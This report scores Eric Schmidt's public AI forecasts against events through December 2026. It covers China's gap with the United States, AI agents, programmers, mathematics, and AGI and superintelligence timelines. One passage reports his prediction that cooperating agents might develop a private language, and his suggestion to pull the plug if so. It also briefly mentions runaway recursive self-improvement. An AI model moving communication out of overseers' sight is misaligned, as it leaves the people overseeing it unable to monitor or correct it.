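# Eric Schmidt's forecasts on AGI and on China's AI progress, scored against events

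## Eric Schmidt, his two AI books and the rules for scoring a forecast

Eric Schmidt (born 1955) is an American computer engineer and investor who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since advised the US government on artificial intelligence. Since 2017 he has made many public forecasts about AI, often specifying a number of years. They concern how close China is to the United States in AI, what AI systems will be able to do, when machines will match or pass human intelligence, and how dangerous that will be. By December 2026, enough of the deadlines had passed to compare many of the forecasts with events.

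### Career

Schmidt earned a doctorate at Berkeley and worked at Sun Microsystems and Novell before Google's founders hired him. He was chief executive until 2011, executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017, and technical adviser until 2020. Those dates come from a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks ties between business and government.

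His defense work began in 2016, when he became the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of executives and academics that advised the Pentagon. According to the Revolving Door Project, the board's recommendations helped launch Project Maven, a 2017 program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise it. A 2022 CNBC investigation, which Newsio republished, describes the commission as unusually influential. The commission recommended $40 billion of federal spending on AI and supplied draft legislation, and Congress passed some sections word for word. In its final report, of March 2021, the commission took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade.

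Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that took on more than a dozen of the commission's staff and continued its work. Goldman (2025) describes him as its chair and major funder in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*.

These posts gave Schmidt access to classified briefings and to the heads of AI companies, so he often knew more than the people listening to him. Because some of them write laws and budgets, his forecasts can also influence events.

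### Financial interests

Schmidt has a large financial stake in the industry he forecasts. According to The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, he owns about 1% of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He put tens of millions of dollars into its Series A funding round in 2021, when the company was valued at $461 million. The sources were anonymous, Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and it is unclear whether he has sold any shares. Anthropic announced the round in May of that year, about four months before NSCAI closed. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that Schmidt already knew Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and had visited Amodei's home in 2018.

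Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day, when the shares were at about $97. A day later the shares had fallen to $85, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at around $1.1 trillion. The lower share price explains only part of the difference, so the two outlets probably counted shares differently. If Schmidt still had 1%, his holding was worth between about $11 billion and $17.5 billion that week.

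His other AI investments include Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. Schmidt (2023) listed "numerous investments" in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form he signed for Congress, and named roles at SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum computing, and Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military. In 2026 he founded Bolt Data & Energy, which aims to build a large network of AI data centers.

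Critics have objected most to Schmidt's investments while he chaired NSCAI. CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him during those years. It found no sign that he broke any rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them all. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were technically legal but "absolutely a conflict of interest". *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure from the public.

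Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that Schmidt's family foundation put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund feeding Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with many AI holdings, while he was publicly warning about Chinese AI. The watchdog considers this two-faced, but he may simply have expected Chinese AI companies to do well and invested accordingly.

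Schmidt's investments don't affect how his forecasts are scored once their deadlines have passed, but they matter before then, when people must decide how far to trust claims that nobody can check yet. The investments mostly give him reason to predict fast progress, huge demand for computing and a tight race with China, all of which would benefit companies he owns. In October 2026, for example, he told an interviewer that AI is no bubble and that Anthropic's revenue growth was double Google's old records, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026). He reportedly holds a stake in Anthropic worth billions. But he bought it when the company was small and unproven, which suggests that he believes what he says about the technology.

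### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed threshold. In 2025 Schmidt used the term for a system as capable as the best human in every intellectual field. Others set a lower bar, such as a system that can do most office work as well as an ordinary employee. A system could meet that lower bar years before it met Schmidt's, so a forecast of AGI by a given year means little without a definition. Schmidt uses "superintelligence" to mean intelligence greater than that of all humans combined.

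Recursive self-improvement is one expected route from the first to the second. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defines it as a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own intelligence without human input. Weaker forms, which leave more of the decisions and work to people, already exist. AI tools speed up the work of researchers who build the next AI, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes how this could turn into a runaway loop.

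A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Schmidt usually calls such models "open source", but strictly that term also requires publishing the code and information needed to build the model.

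### Scoring a forecast

To score one of Schmidt's forecasts, a reader needs its date, its exact wording, its deadline and an observation that would settle it. In October 2026, Schmidt guessed that a company of 10,000 has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). The guess includes a number, but it can't be scored because it has no deadline and there is no agreed way to measure whether a company needs someone.

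The possible verdicts are:

- Right: what he described happened by the deadline.
- Partly right: one distinct part of the claim came true in time and another did not, or events came close to the figure he gave.
- Wrong: the deadline passed and the event had not happened.
- Too vague to score: the claim has no deadline or no measure, or its wording is so hedged that nothing could contradict it.
- Not yet due: the deadline falls after December 2026, whatever the trend looks like.

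A forecast must have a deadline to be scored, because a claim without one can come true at any time but can never fail. Counting only the successes would inflate the record of anyone who avoids dates. If events have moved toward an undated claim, this report notes it without scoring it. A statement about the present, such as how far behind China is today, needs no separate deadline because it is judged as of the day Schmidt made it.

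Schmidt often reports what other people believe. Those beliefs should be listed separately from his own forecasts, and they count as his only where he endorses them. For example, he speaks of a "San Francisco consensus" among AI builders that AGI is a few years away. If AGI does not come on that schedule, the builders were wrong, but Schmidt may still have described their belief accurately. If they turn out to be right, he gets no credit unless he endorsed their forecast.

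A conditional forecast gets a verdict only if its condition held. Suppose someone warns that China will take the lead unless the United States changes course. If the United States does change course and China does not take the lead, we can't tell whether the warning was correct or there was never any danger. Schmidt's commission was trying to bring about such a change and had some success. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 included $75 million for carrying out its recommendations.

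### *The Age of AI* (2021)

*The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) is about what machine learning will do to knowledge, politics and war. Henry Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher is a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason, which is too broad to test. Many of the book's narrower statements are hedged. For example, once AI does a task better than people, failing to use it "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent".

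Four claims come closer to being forecasts. They are too vague to score because none has a deadline, but later events are relevant to each.

The clearest forecast concerns false content. Kissinger and colleagues expected programs that generate text and images to enrich the supply of information, but wrote that without checks "they will likely also blur the line between reality and fantasy". Later events fit the forecast. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden in calls urging New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The forecast was fairly safe, since fake videos and fluent machine-written text both existed by 2021. It also assumed an absence of checks, and governments and platforms have since introduced some, so that condition has only partly held.

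The book is more tentative about military decisions. Marc Rotenberg, in a critical review for Issues in Science and Technology titled *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, cites its suggestion that commanders might defer to an AI that would sacrifice some citizens to save a larger number, though he adds that the book is more careful later. AI has moved further into military work, and Project Maven now includes AI-guided targeting and planning software, according to the Revolving Door Project. But an officer who uses software to find targets has not necessarily deferred to it, and armed forces seldom publish enough to tell, so the claim would be hard to check even if it had a date.

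In the boldest of the four, the authors wrote that because machine learning will drive AI for the foreseeable future, "humans will remain unaware of ...". Five years later, this has mostly held, as developers still cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do. But "unaware" was too strong, because researchers can now identify some of the concepts inside a model and trace some of its steps. In the review, Rotenberg objected that the authors treated as settled an outcome that people could still contest, for instance by demanding that AI systems be transparent.

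The last claim is that "new divides will appear within and between societies", separating those who adopt AI from those who opt out or lack the means to develop or acquire it. The cost of building frontier models supports this. According to figures Osmonbekov gives, Anthropic alone spent $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than most companies and many governments could afford. Using a finished model is far cheaper, and the divide is narrower there.

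The book said that all-knowing, all-controlling machines "remain the stuff of science fiction". That was correct in 2021, and the book did not predict when it might change. By November 2026, Croxton was reporting on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

### *Genesis* (2024)

*Genesis* appeared on November 19, 2024. Schmidt's co-authors were Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and Kissinger, who had died the year before. Schmidt presented the book at Princeton the next day, and Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024) quotes three forecasts from the event. They are more clearly his own than a sentence in a book with three authors, because he spoke them himself. None has a deadline either, so all seven claims are unscored.

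The most striking is about AI as a universal expert, which the book calls a "polymath in your pocket". When the university's provost, Jen Rexford, brought up the idea, Schmidt replied that AI systems were already scoring 80 or 90% on tests of graduate-level knowledge in every field, which no single person could do. He said that agents, which use such knowledge to solve problems, would come next, and that the polymath would then be available to "every citizen of the world".

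This forecast covers both how capable the polymath is and how many people can use it. Schmidt has done well on capability, since one general-purpose model can now do expert-level work in many subjects. The verdict on access depends on what "available" means. More than a billion people use AI, and anyone in a permitted location with a phone and an internet connection can open a free chatbot. Billions of people still do not use one, and many have no internet access. The forecast is also in some tension with the earlier book's expectation of new divides, although both could be right if basic access spreads widely while the strongest systems remain expensive.

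Schmidt also told the audience to expect "a Cambrian explosion of medical solutions". Language models work by predicting the next word, and he reasoned that predicting the next part of a protein sequence is algorithmically very similar. This argument supports the view that AI will help scientists propose new molecules, but it does not cover the slower next stage, in which researchers must test a treatment on patients, often for years. He also did not say how many new treatments would count as an explosion.

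His third forecast was that AI would develop the new materials that fission, fusion and power transmission require. One could in principle check this by finding out how a future reactor's makers found its materials, but he did not say which reactor, by when, or how large a part AI would have to play. He made no forecast about education, but he asked why no AI system yet teaches everyone in their own language and in the way they learn, and said that it struck him as "a learnable proposition".

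## Forecasts of when China would catch up with the United States

Schmidt has estimated the distance between American and Chinese AI about a dozen times since 2017, and his figures have risen as well as fallen. He put the US lead at one or two years in 2021 and at two or three in spring 2024. That November he said China had caught up or nearly so, and in 2026 he settled on about six months. The clearest way to check these figures is to measure the capability gap, which is how long the best Chinese models take to match what the best American ones could already do.

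### Beijing's dates and Schmidt's own, 2017

On November 1, 2017, at a summit of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Schmidt described a plan that the Chinese government had published in July. In his summary, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, wrongly presented this as his own forecast.

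His summary also went further than the plan, which aimed for world-leading results by 2025 only in some technologies and applications. As a forecast about the best AI models, his summary was wrong, since American models still led at the end of 2025. But the dates came from the Chinese government, and Schmidt quoted them to argue that the US government should stop cutting research budgets and turning away foreign scientists.

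He himself forecast that the US lead would last five more years "and then that China will catch up extremely quickly". He was right about the five years, which ended in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and Baidu did not introduce its Chinese rival until the following March. The rest of the forecast is too vague to score, because he did not say how fast "extremely quickly" was or whether catching up meant drawing level. The gap narrowed over the next four years, as he expected, but did not close.

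### The Senate hearing and the commission's warning, 2021

Schmidt first put a number of years on the US lead on February 23, 2021, when he replied to Senator Joni Ernst that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or ten" (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security*, 2022). He reasoned that software spreads, so China would immediately adopt anything that researchers invented in the open.

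The figure is too vague to score because it covers all of AI, and the gap varied by field. He also thought China led by five years in e-commerce systems and electronic payments, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, published the following week. For language models, one or two years was a reasonable guess. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size, PanGu-α, eleven months later, though size is a poor guide to quality.

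On March 1, Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its *Final Report*. The report said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". Schmidt made nearly the same claim in his written testimony, but he omitted the condition and used the word "could".

The decade ends in March 2031, so the forecast cannot be scored yet, and it may never be possible to score it. The commission wanted the government to double non-defense spending on AI research each year, to $32 billion by 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Congress did not adopt the whole program, but in 2022 it passed large subsidies for chip factories, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. American companies then spent far more on AI than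 the commission had asked the government to spend. The forecast was conditional on the trends of 2021 continuing, and because they changed, that condition appears not to have held.

### A lead of two or three years, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that China was "a couple years behind" but that "they're going to win". According to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*, he said China was behind because it had started late, lacked enough Chinese-language text for training and had lost access to the best chips. He did not say when China would win, so only his estimate of the gap can be checked.

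By the following spring, he sounded more confident about the American position. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, he estimated that China was about two years behind, "having now reviewed the scene there at some length". He told Bloomberg that the lead was probably two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", and would "continue for a while", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. In a talk at Stanford that spring, he said he expected the lead to grow.

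Four arguments supported this view, and they have fared differently.

Schmidt told Gardels that the US chip controls were "effectively a cost tax", because a developer can train the same model on slower chips by using more of them. That was a good description, and it implied that China could eventually catch up. But he underestimated how much Chinese engineers could reduce the extra cost by training more efficiently. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The run used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the controls.

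**A ten-year lead in chips.** At Stanford, Schmidt said the United States was roughly ten years ahead in the most advanced chips. If he meant that China would need that long to make such chips itself, the forecast cannot be checked before 2034. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, September 2026) still calls chips the "one undeniable advantage" of the United States. But a ten-year lead in making chips gives the United States a ten-year lead in AI only if China cannot get the chips another way. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, bought weaker Nvidia chips that were still legal, and rented computers abroad.

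**Censorship.** Schmidt argued that China would tightly restrict generative AI because it threatens the party's control of information. China does require developers to keep forbidden political content out of their chatbots. This requirement has little effect on a model's ability to write software or solve equations, which is mostly what capability tests measure. It has not obviously slowed adoption either, and by 2026 Schmidt was praising how quickly China puts AI to use.

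**Dependence on Western models.** Schmidt said that "essentially all of the work I saw" on his latest visit to China began with Western open models. This may have been true of the laboratories he saw, but it was a poor basis for predicting what would follow. Alibaba and DeepSeek were already training their own large models, and by November 2025 Chinese open models had begun to pull ahead in downloads, according to Fortune (2025).

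The forecast of a growing lead had no deadline, so it goes unscored, but it aged badly. Schmidt abandoned it within about six months.

### The revision of November 2024

The earliest firm date for Schmidt's change of mind is Monday, November 18, 2024, when he returned to Harvard. He said Washington had expected hardware limits to hold China back, "and it worked for a while", but Chinese companies "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". The Harvard Crimson reported that he had described the United States as falling behind, but he does not say that in any of the remarks it quotes.

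He was more specific in a Bloomberg interview about *Genesis*, which came out the next day. He said he had been wrong to believe that China was two to two and a half years behind. In the previous couple of weeks, he said, Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, the models are Qwen and "Hongyong". Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and the other is almost certainly Tencent's Hunyuan. The timing fits Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released on November 5, and a Qwen model for programming, which Alibaba released a week later. He concluded that China had caught up or was "very close behind".

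On December 15 he told ABC News that China had caught up "in the last six months", and this time he named DeepSeek, which was still little known in the United States. The company had previewed its reasoning model, R1, in November but did not release the full version until January 20, 2025, nine weeks after Schmidt's Harvard appearance. He deserves credit for changing his mind before that release, which alarmed American investors and politicians.

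R1 provided much better evidence for his new view. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and an account of its training, so outsiders could test it. In November Schmidt had only a few strong releases to go on, none of which matched o1 at reasoning. It was premature to say that China had "caught up", though "very close behind" was right.

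Schmidt grew more doubtful about China again in 2025, even after R1's release. In September he said export controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), although he thought China was doing very well at applications. In a later talk at Harvard, he warned that China might fall behind for lack of funding, Chang reported in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*.

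Schmidt's account of Chinese funding had reversed within about a year. In November 2024 he had partly credited state subsidies for China's progress, saying that the Chinese "over-invest in key areas". Both accounts could be true, since a government can spend heavily on chip factories and power plants while AI start-ups struggle to raise capital. But an argument that can explain either a Chinese surge or a slowdown is little help in forecasting which will happen.

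### Six months, 2026

Schmidt next revised the figure in a talk at the Special Competitive Studies Project's AI+ Expo. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but "the most recent analysis is China's within 6 months". He called that "a nanosecond" in his industry.

The talk dates from early May 2026, not from the 2025 expo. Schmidt mentions that DeepSeek released its V4 model a week earlier, and V4 did not exist in 2025. The 2025 expo took place in June, as Goldman's report from the hall shows. On May 13, 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) posted that he had spoken "last week", and IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology report, also dates the remark to May 2026.

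He has kept to the figure since. On July 1 the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA reported that he had told the economist Alan Blinder that China was half a year behind. On October 22, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, he said that the gap had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

Both times he said the gap had narrowed steadily, from one or two years to six months. That account omits his statement on national television in late 2024 that China had already caught up. Either he came to think he had overreacted to the first strong Chinese models, or he was using "caught up" loosely. He relied on his visits to China for his 2024 estimates, but in May 2026 he took the six-month figure from an analysis by someone he did not name.

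### His estimates against the measurements

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap by combining many benchmarks into one scale of capability. For each level on the scale, it counts the months between the first American model to reach it and the first Chinese one. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

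By that measure, Schmidt's estimates of 2023 and early 2024 were too high, and even the low end of "two or three years" is well outside the range. But nobody can measure such a lag until it has closed. When he spoke in October 2023, GPT-4 was seven months old and no Chinese model had clearly matched it, so he had to guess how much longer that would take.

| Date | Schmidt's estimate or forecast | What happened, or what others found | Verdict |
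|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | US leads for five more years | US still ahead in Nov 2022 | Right |
| Nov 2017 | China then catches up "extremely quickly" | Gap narrowed but did not close | Too vague to score |
| Feb 2021 | US one or two years ahead | No measure covering all of AI | Too vague to score |
| March 2021 | China could lead within a decade if trends do not change (NSCAI) | Trends changed; decade ends in 2031 | Not yet due |
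| Oct 2023 | China a couple of years behind | Epoch AI: 4 to 14 months since 2023 | Wrong |
| Oct 2023 | China is "going to win" | No date given | Too vague to score |
| Spring 2024 | China two to three years behind | Epoch AI: 4 to 14 months | Wrong |
| Nov and Dec 2024 | China has caught up or is very close | R1 matched o1 about four months after its preview | Partly right |
| Mid-2025, as he recalled it | China one to two years behind | Epoch AI: 7 months on average | Partly right |
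| May to Oct 2026 | China about six months behind | Experts: about six months | Right |

The last verdict rests on weaker evidence than the others. Volz and Metz report that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave the same figure at Harvard in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These are opinions, and people in the same circles may be repeating one another. Sullivan, for example, shared the stage with the head of the think tank that Schmidt chairs. Still, six months is close to the average Epoch AI measured.

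The gap between Chinese and American models also varies widely by type of work, which a single number doesn't show. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models against American ones. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Models that score alike on exam questions can differ much more on long practical jobs, in which a mistake at one step spoils the rest. The center compared shares of tasks solved, which cannot easily be converted into months of lag.

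*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight group on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, readers often take the gap between open and closed models for the gap between China and the United States. But Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship private, so a comparison limited to open models can miss some of China's best models. All public tests also leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

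China may even be ahead of the United States in putting AI to use. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators at the 2021 hearing that America's biggest problem was China's faster adoption of new technology, not its research. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing in other areas partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing wants them to. A country can be six months behind in models, years behind in chips and ahead in adoption, which is one reason Schmidt could warn of defeat and boast of a lead in the same year.

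### Distillation and rented chips

The gap may have narrowed partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the smaller gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

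If the official is right, Schmidt's argument about Chinese dependence on Western models was better than it looked. Chinese developers no longer need to start from a Western model's weights, but some may still need to train on its outputs. This method, called distillation, works better for following than for overtaking, because the stronger model must exist before anyone can copy it. That could help explain why the gap has shrunk to months but hasn't closed.

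Chinese laboratories have also gotten around the controls by renting computing power from data centers outside China, which lets them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

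To see how much that could matter, suppose that American models improve steadily and that each new model from a Chinese laboratory is six months behind when it appears. If the laboratory releases a model every six months, its lag grows to twelve months before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one only once a year, the lag grows to eighteen months and averages twelve. The national gap would widen by less than this if Chinese laboratories released their models at different times, because the newest model would set the gap. By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, too short to affect any of the measurements.

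## Forecasts of AI agents, AGI and self-improving AI

Most of Schmidt's forecasts about AI's capabilities belong to one argument, which he has repeated with small changes since 2024. He predicts that AI systems will take in more text, start carrying out tasks by themselves, and become very good at programming and mathematics, the skills on which AI research depends. They will then speed up that research until they surpass the people who built them. By December 2026 the early steps had largely happened, though not always on his schedule, but the last step had not.

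### How the argument works

In a talk at Stanford in spring 2024, Schmidt named three technologies that would arrive together, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*. The first was a very large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which he compared to short-term memory. He said companies needed about a year to train a model, so its knowledge was always out of date, but a user could fix that by giving it recent documents. He told Gardels that a long window also lets a user feed an answer back in and ask for the next step, so the model can work through a long task.

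The others were agents and "text-to-action", his term for turning a plain-language request into working software. His example of an agent was a model that reads about chemistry, forms hypotheses, tests them in a laboratory and adds the results to its knowledge base.

Programming and mathematics come early in this account because a computer can check the work. An AI system can practice writing programs by running them against tests, without a person to grade it. In March 2026 Schmidt described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test, starts the AI at seven in the evening and goes to bed, and the AI finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt said the same job would have taken him and ten Google programmers six months, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026).

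In the same interview he explained how people in San Francisco expect superintelligence to follow. In their scenario, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers builds an AI research agent. The agents need no pay or housing, so the company can run as many as it has electricity for, perhaps a million. Progress, already fast with a thousand people, becomes far faster.

This step is weaker than it sounds, because a million copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they would add less than a million independent researchers. They also need to run experiments, which use the same chips and electricity as the agents. Schmidt has long treated power as the main constraint, and *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reported his view that the United States was ill-equipped for this "natural limit". In March 2026 he estimated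 that the country would be short 92 gigawatts by 2030, the output of about 60 nuclear plants. If he is right, the shortage would severely limit both the agents and their experiments.

### The forecasts of spring 2024

Schmidt gave the talk months before Stanford posted the video in August 2024. *What Eric Schmidt Says About AI’s Future, Competition, and Industry Shifts*, by Code Mala Tang, links to a transcript whose file name places the talk in a 2024 course. The interviewer mentions Stargate, a $100 billion data center project that first made the news on March 29. Schmidt says the government is still trying to ban TikTok, which suggests he spoke before President Biden signed the law against it on April 24. The talk therefore most likely took place in April 2024, so "in the next year" ended in April 2025.

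Schmidt was right about very large context windows, though this was an easy forecast. Google had announced a model with a window of a million tokens (roughly 700,000 words) in February 2024, before he spoke, and offered two million by the end of June.

Schmidt was partly right about agents. By April 2025 OpenAI was selling agents that could operate a web browser or write a research report, and Anthropic had released one that edited code. But Schmidt had defined an agent as a model that "can learn something new". These products could look things up and keep notes, but completing a task did not change the underlying model.

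Schmidt was right about text-to-action, at least for small programs. By early 2025, people who could not code were making simple apps by describing them. He also said that the three technologies, once delivered at scale, would affect the world far more than social media had. This forecast is too vague to score because he did not say when they would reach that scale or how to compare the effects.

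His best-known example was the command "Make me a copy of TikTok", which also told an AI to take all of TikTok's users and music, produce the program in 30 seconds, release it, and try something different if it had not gone viral within an hour. When the interviewer asked whether this would come in the next year or two, Schmidt replied "Very soon", so the latest reasonable deadline was April 2026. The forecast was partly right. By then a coding agent could build a working short-video app from a description, but not in 30 seconds. Getting the users and music was never a programming problem. As the commentator in Scraps from the Loft pointed out, TikTok keeps them behind its own security, and better code does not bring an audience.

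Schmidt was wrong about the "infinite" context window. He told Gardels in 2024 that people were inventing one "this year", but no leading company released a model with an unlimited window that year. Google researchers did publish a method in April 2024 for handling text of any length, which may be what he had in mind, but it loses detail because it compresses older text into a fixed-size memory. The error did little harm to his larger argument, because agents now handle long jobs by summarizing their earlier work and saving notes to files, so they do not need to hold everything in the context window at once.

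In the Gardels interview, Schmidt made two forecasts that come due in spring 2029. He predicted that AI would produce "1,000-step recipes" for important problems in medicine, materials and climate change. He also predicted that within five years, "not 10", people would live among many powerful agents that solve problems together. The agents might communicate in a language of their own, he said, and he suggested pulling the plug if they do.

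### Programmers and mathematicians, 2025

On April 10, 2025, at a summit on AI and biotechnology in Washington, Schmidt made two forecasts for the following year. According to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he said "We believe, as an industry," that by then "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers". He also expected AI to match "graduate level mathematicians that are at tippy top of graduate math programs". Both forecasts count as his because he said "we", although he was describing the industry's view.

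The forecast about programmers was wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million software developers, quality analysts and testers in 2024. Replacing the vast majority of them would have eliminated more than a million American jobs by April 2026, and nothing close to that happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did find, using payroll records, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. But that decline began well before Schmidt spoke, and employment of older developers held up.

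Schmidt's forecast would have been more accurate if he had said that AI would write most of the code. It now does so at the leading AI companies, which still employ many engineers to decide what to build, direct the agents and check the results. Schmidt described this arrangement himself in March 2026, a few weeks before his deadline, when he said that programmers were becoming directors of a programming system and that the best of them would grow more valuable because people still had to control it.

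By October, Schmidt was talking about AI replacing office coordinators instead. Fore reports his story of an unnamed friend who had laid off 20% of his workforce, including the "glue people" who planned work and passed information around. The anecdote covers only one company, and Schmidt gave no date by which others would follow.

On a reasonable reading, his forecast about mathematics came true before its April 2026 deadline, although "tippy top" has no agreed test. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By January 2026 AI had also solved a few open research problems, mostly minor ones that a very good graduate student might solve.

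In late November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard. These proofs came seven months too late to settle Schmidt's April forecast, but they bear on a later one. On December 1, 2025, he told a Harvard audience that "many people believe that there will be AI mathematicians in the next year", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. The proofs bore out that belief about a week before the year ended, unless a mathematician must also work without human partners.

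According to InternetUA, Schmidt said in October 2026 that AI had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems in the previous month. He does not regard such proofs as AGI, and said that a model given all the mathematics known in 1902 still could not discover general relativity. He expects the real breakthrough when AI can apply a pattern from one field to another, such as using the physics of fluids to design a battery.

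### Dates for AGI and superintelligence

Schmidt's most quoted dates also come from his April 2025 talk. He said that AGI would arrive "within three to five years" and superintelligence within six. He first stated the AGI date in his own voice, but he applied the label "San Francisco consensus", meaning the view of AI builders, to both dates, so it is unclear how far he endorsed the AGI date. Futurism presented the AGI date as his own prediction and the superintelligence date as the consensus, while Straight Arrow News attributed both to him.

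In Paris that July, Schmidt said the consensus was that the entire world would change in two to six years, with an average guess of three, but he added that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organizer's summary of the talk, gives his personal estimate as about six years. He said of superintelligence, "I think this will occur within a decade", according to Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. This is his plainest personal forecast of superintelligence, and it allows four more years than the consensus he had reported in April.

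In Paris, he also proposed a test for superintelligence. A system would pass if it proved something that people know to be true, but in a way that no human could understand. This test is easier to check than his usual definition, intelligence beyond that of all humans combined, because a computer can verify a proof even if no mathematician can follow it.

| When he said it | Forecast | Whose figure | Deadline |
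|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in three to five years | Consensus, partly in his own voice | April 2028 to April 2030 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence within six years | Consensus | April 2031 |
| July 2025 | The world transformed in two to six years | Consensus | July 2027 to July 2031 |
| July 2025 | The world transformed in about six years | His own | Mid-2031 |
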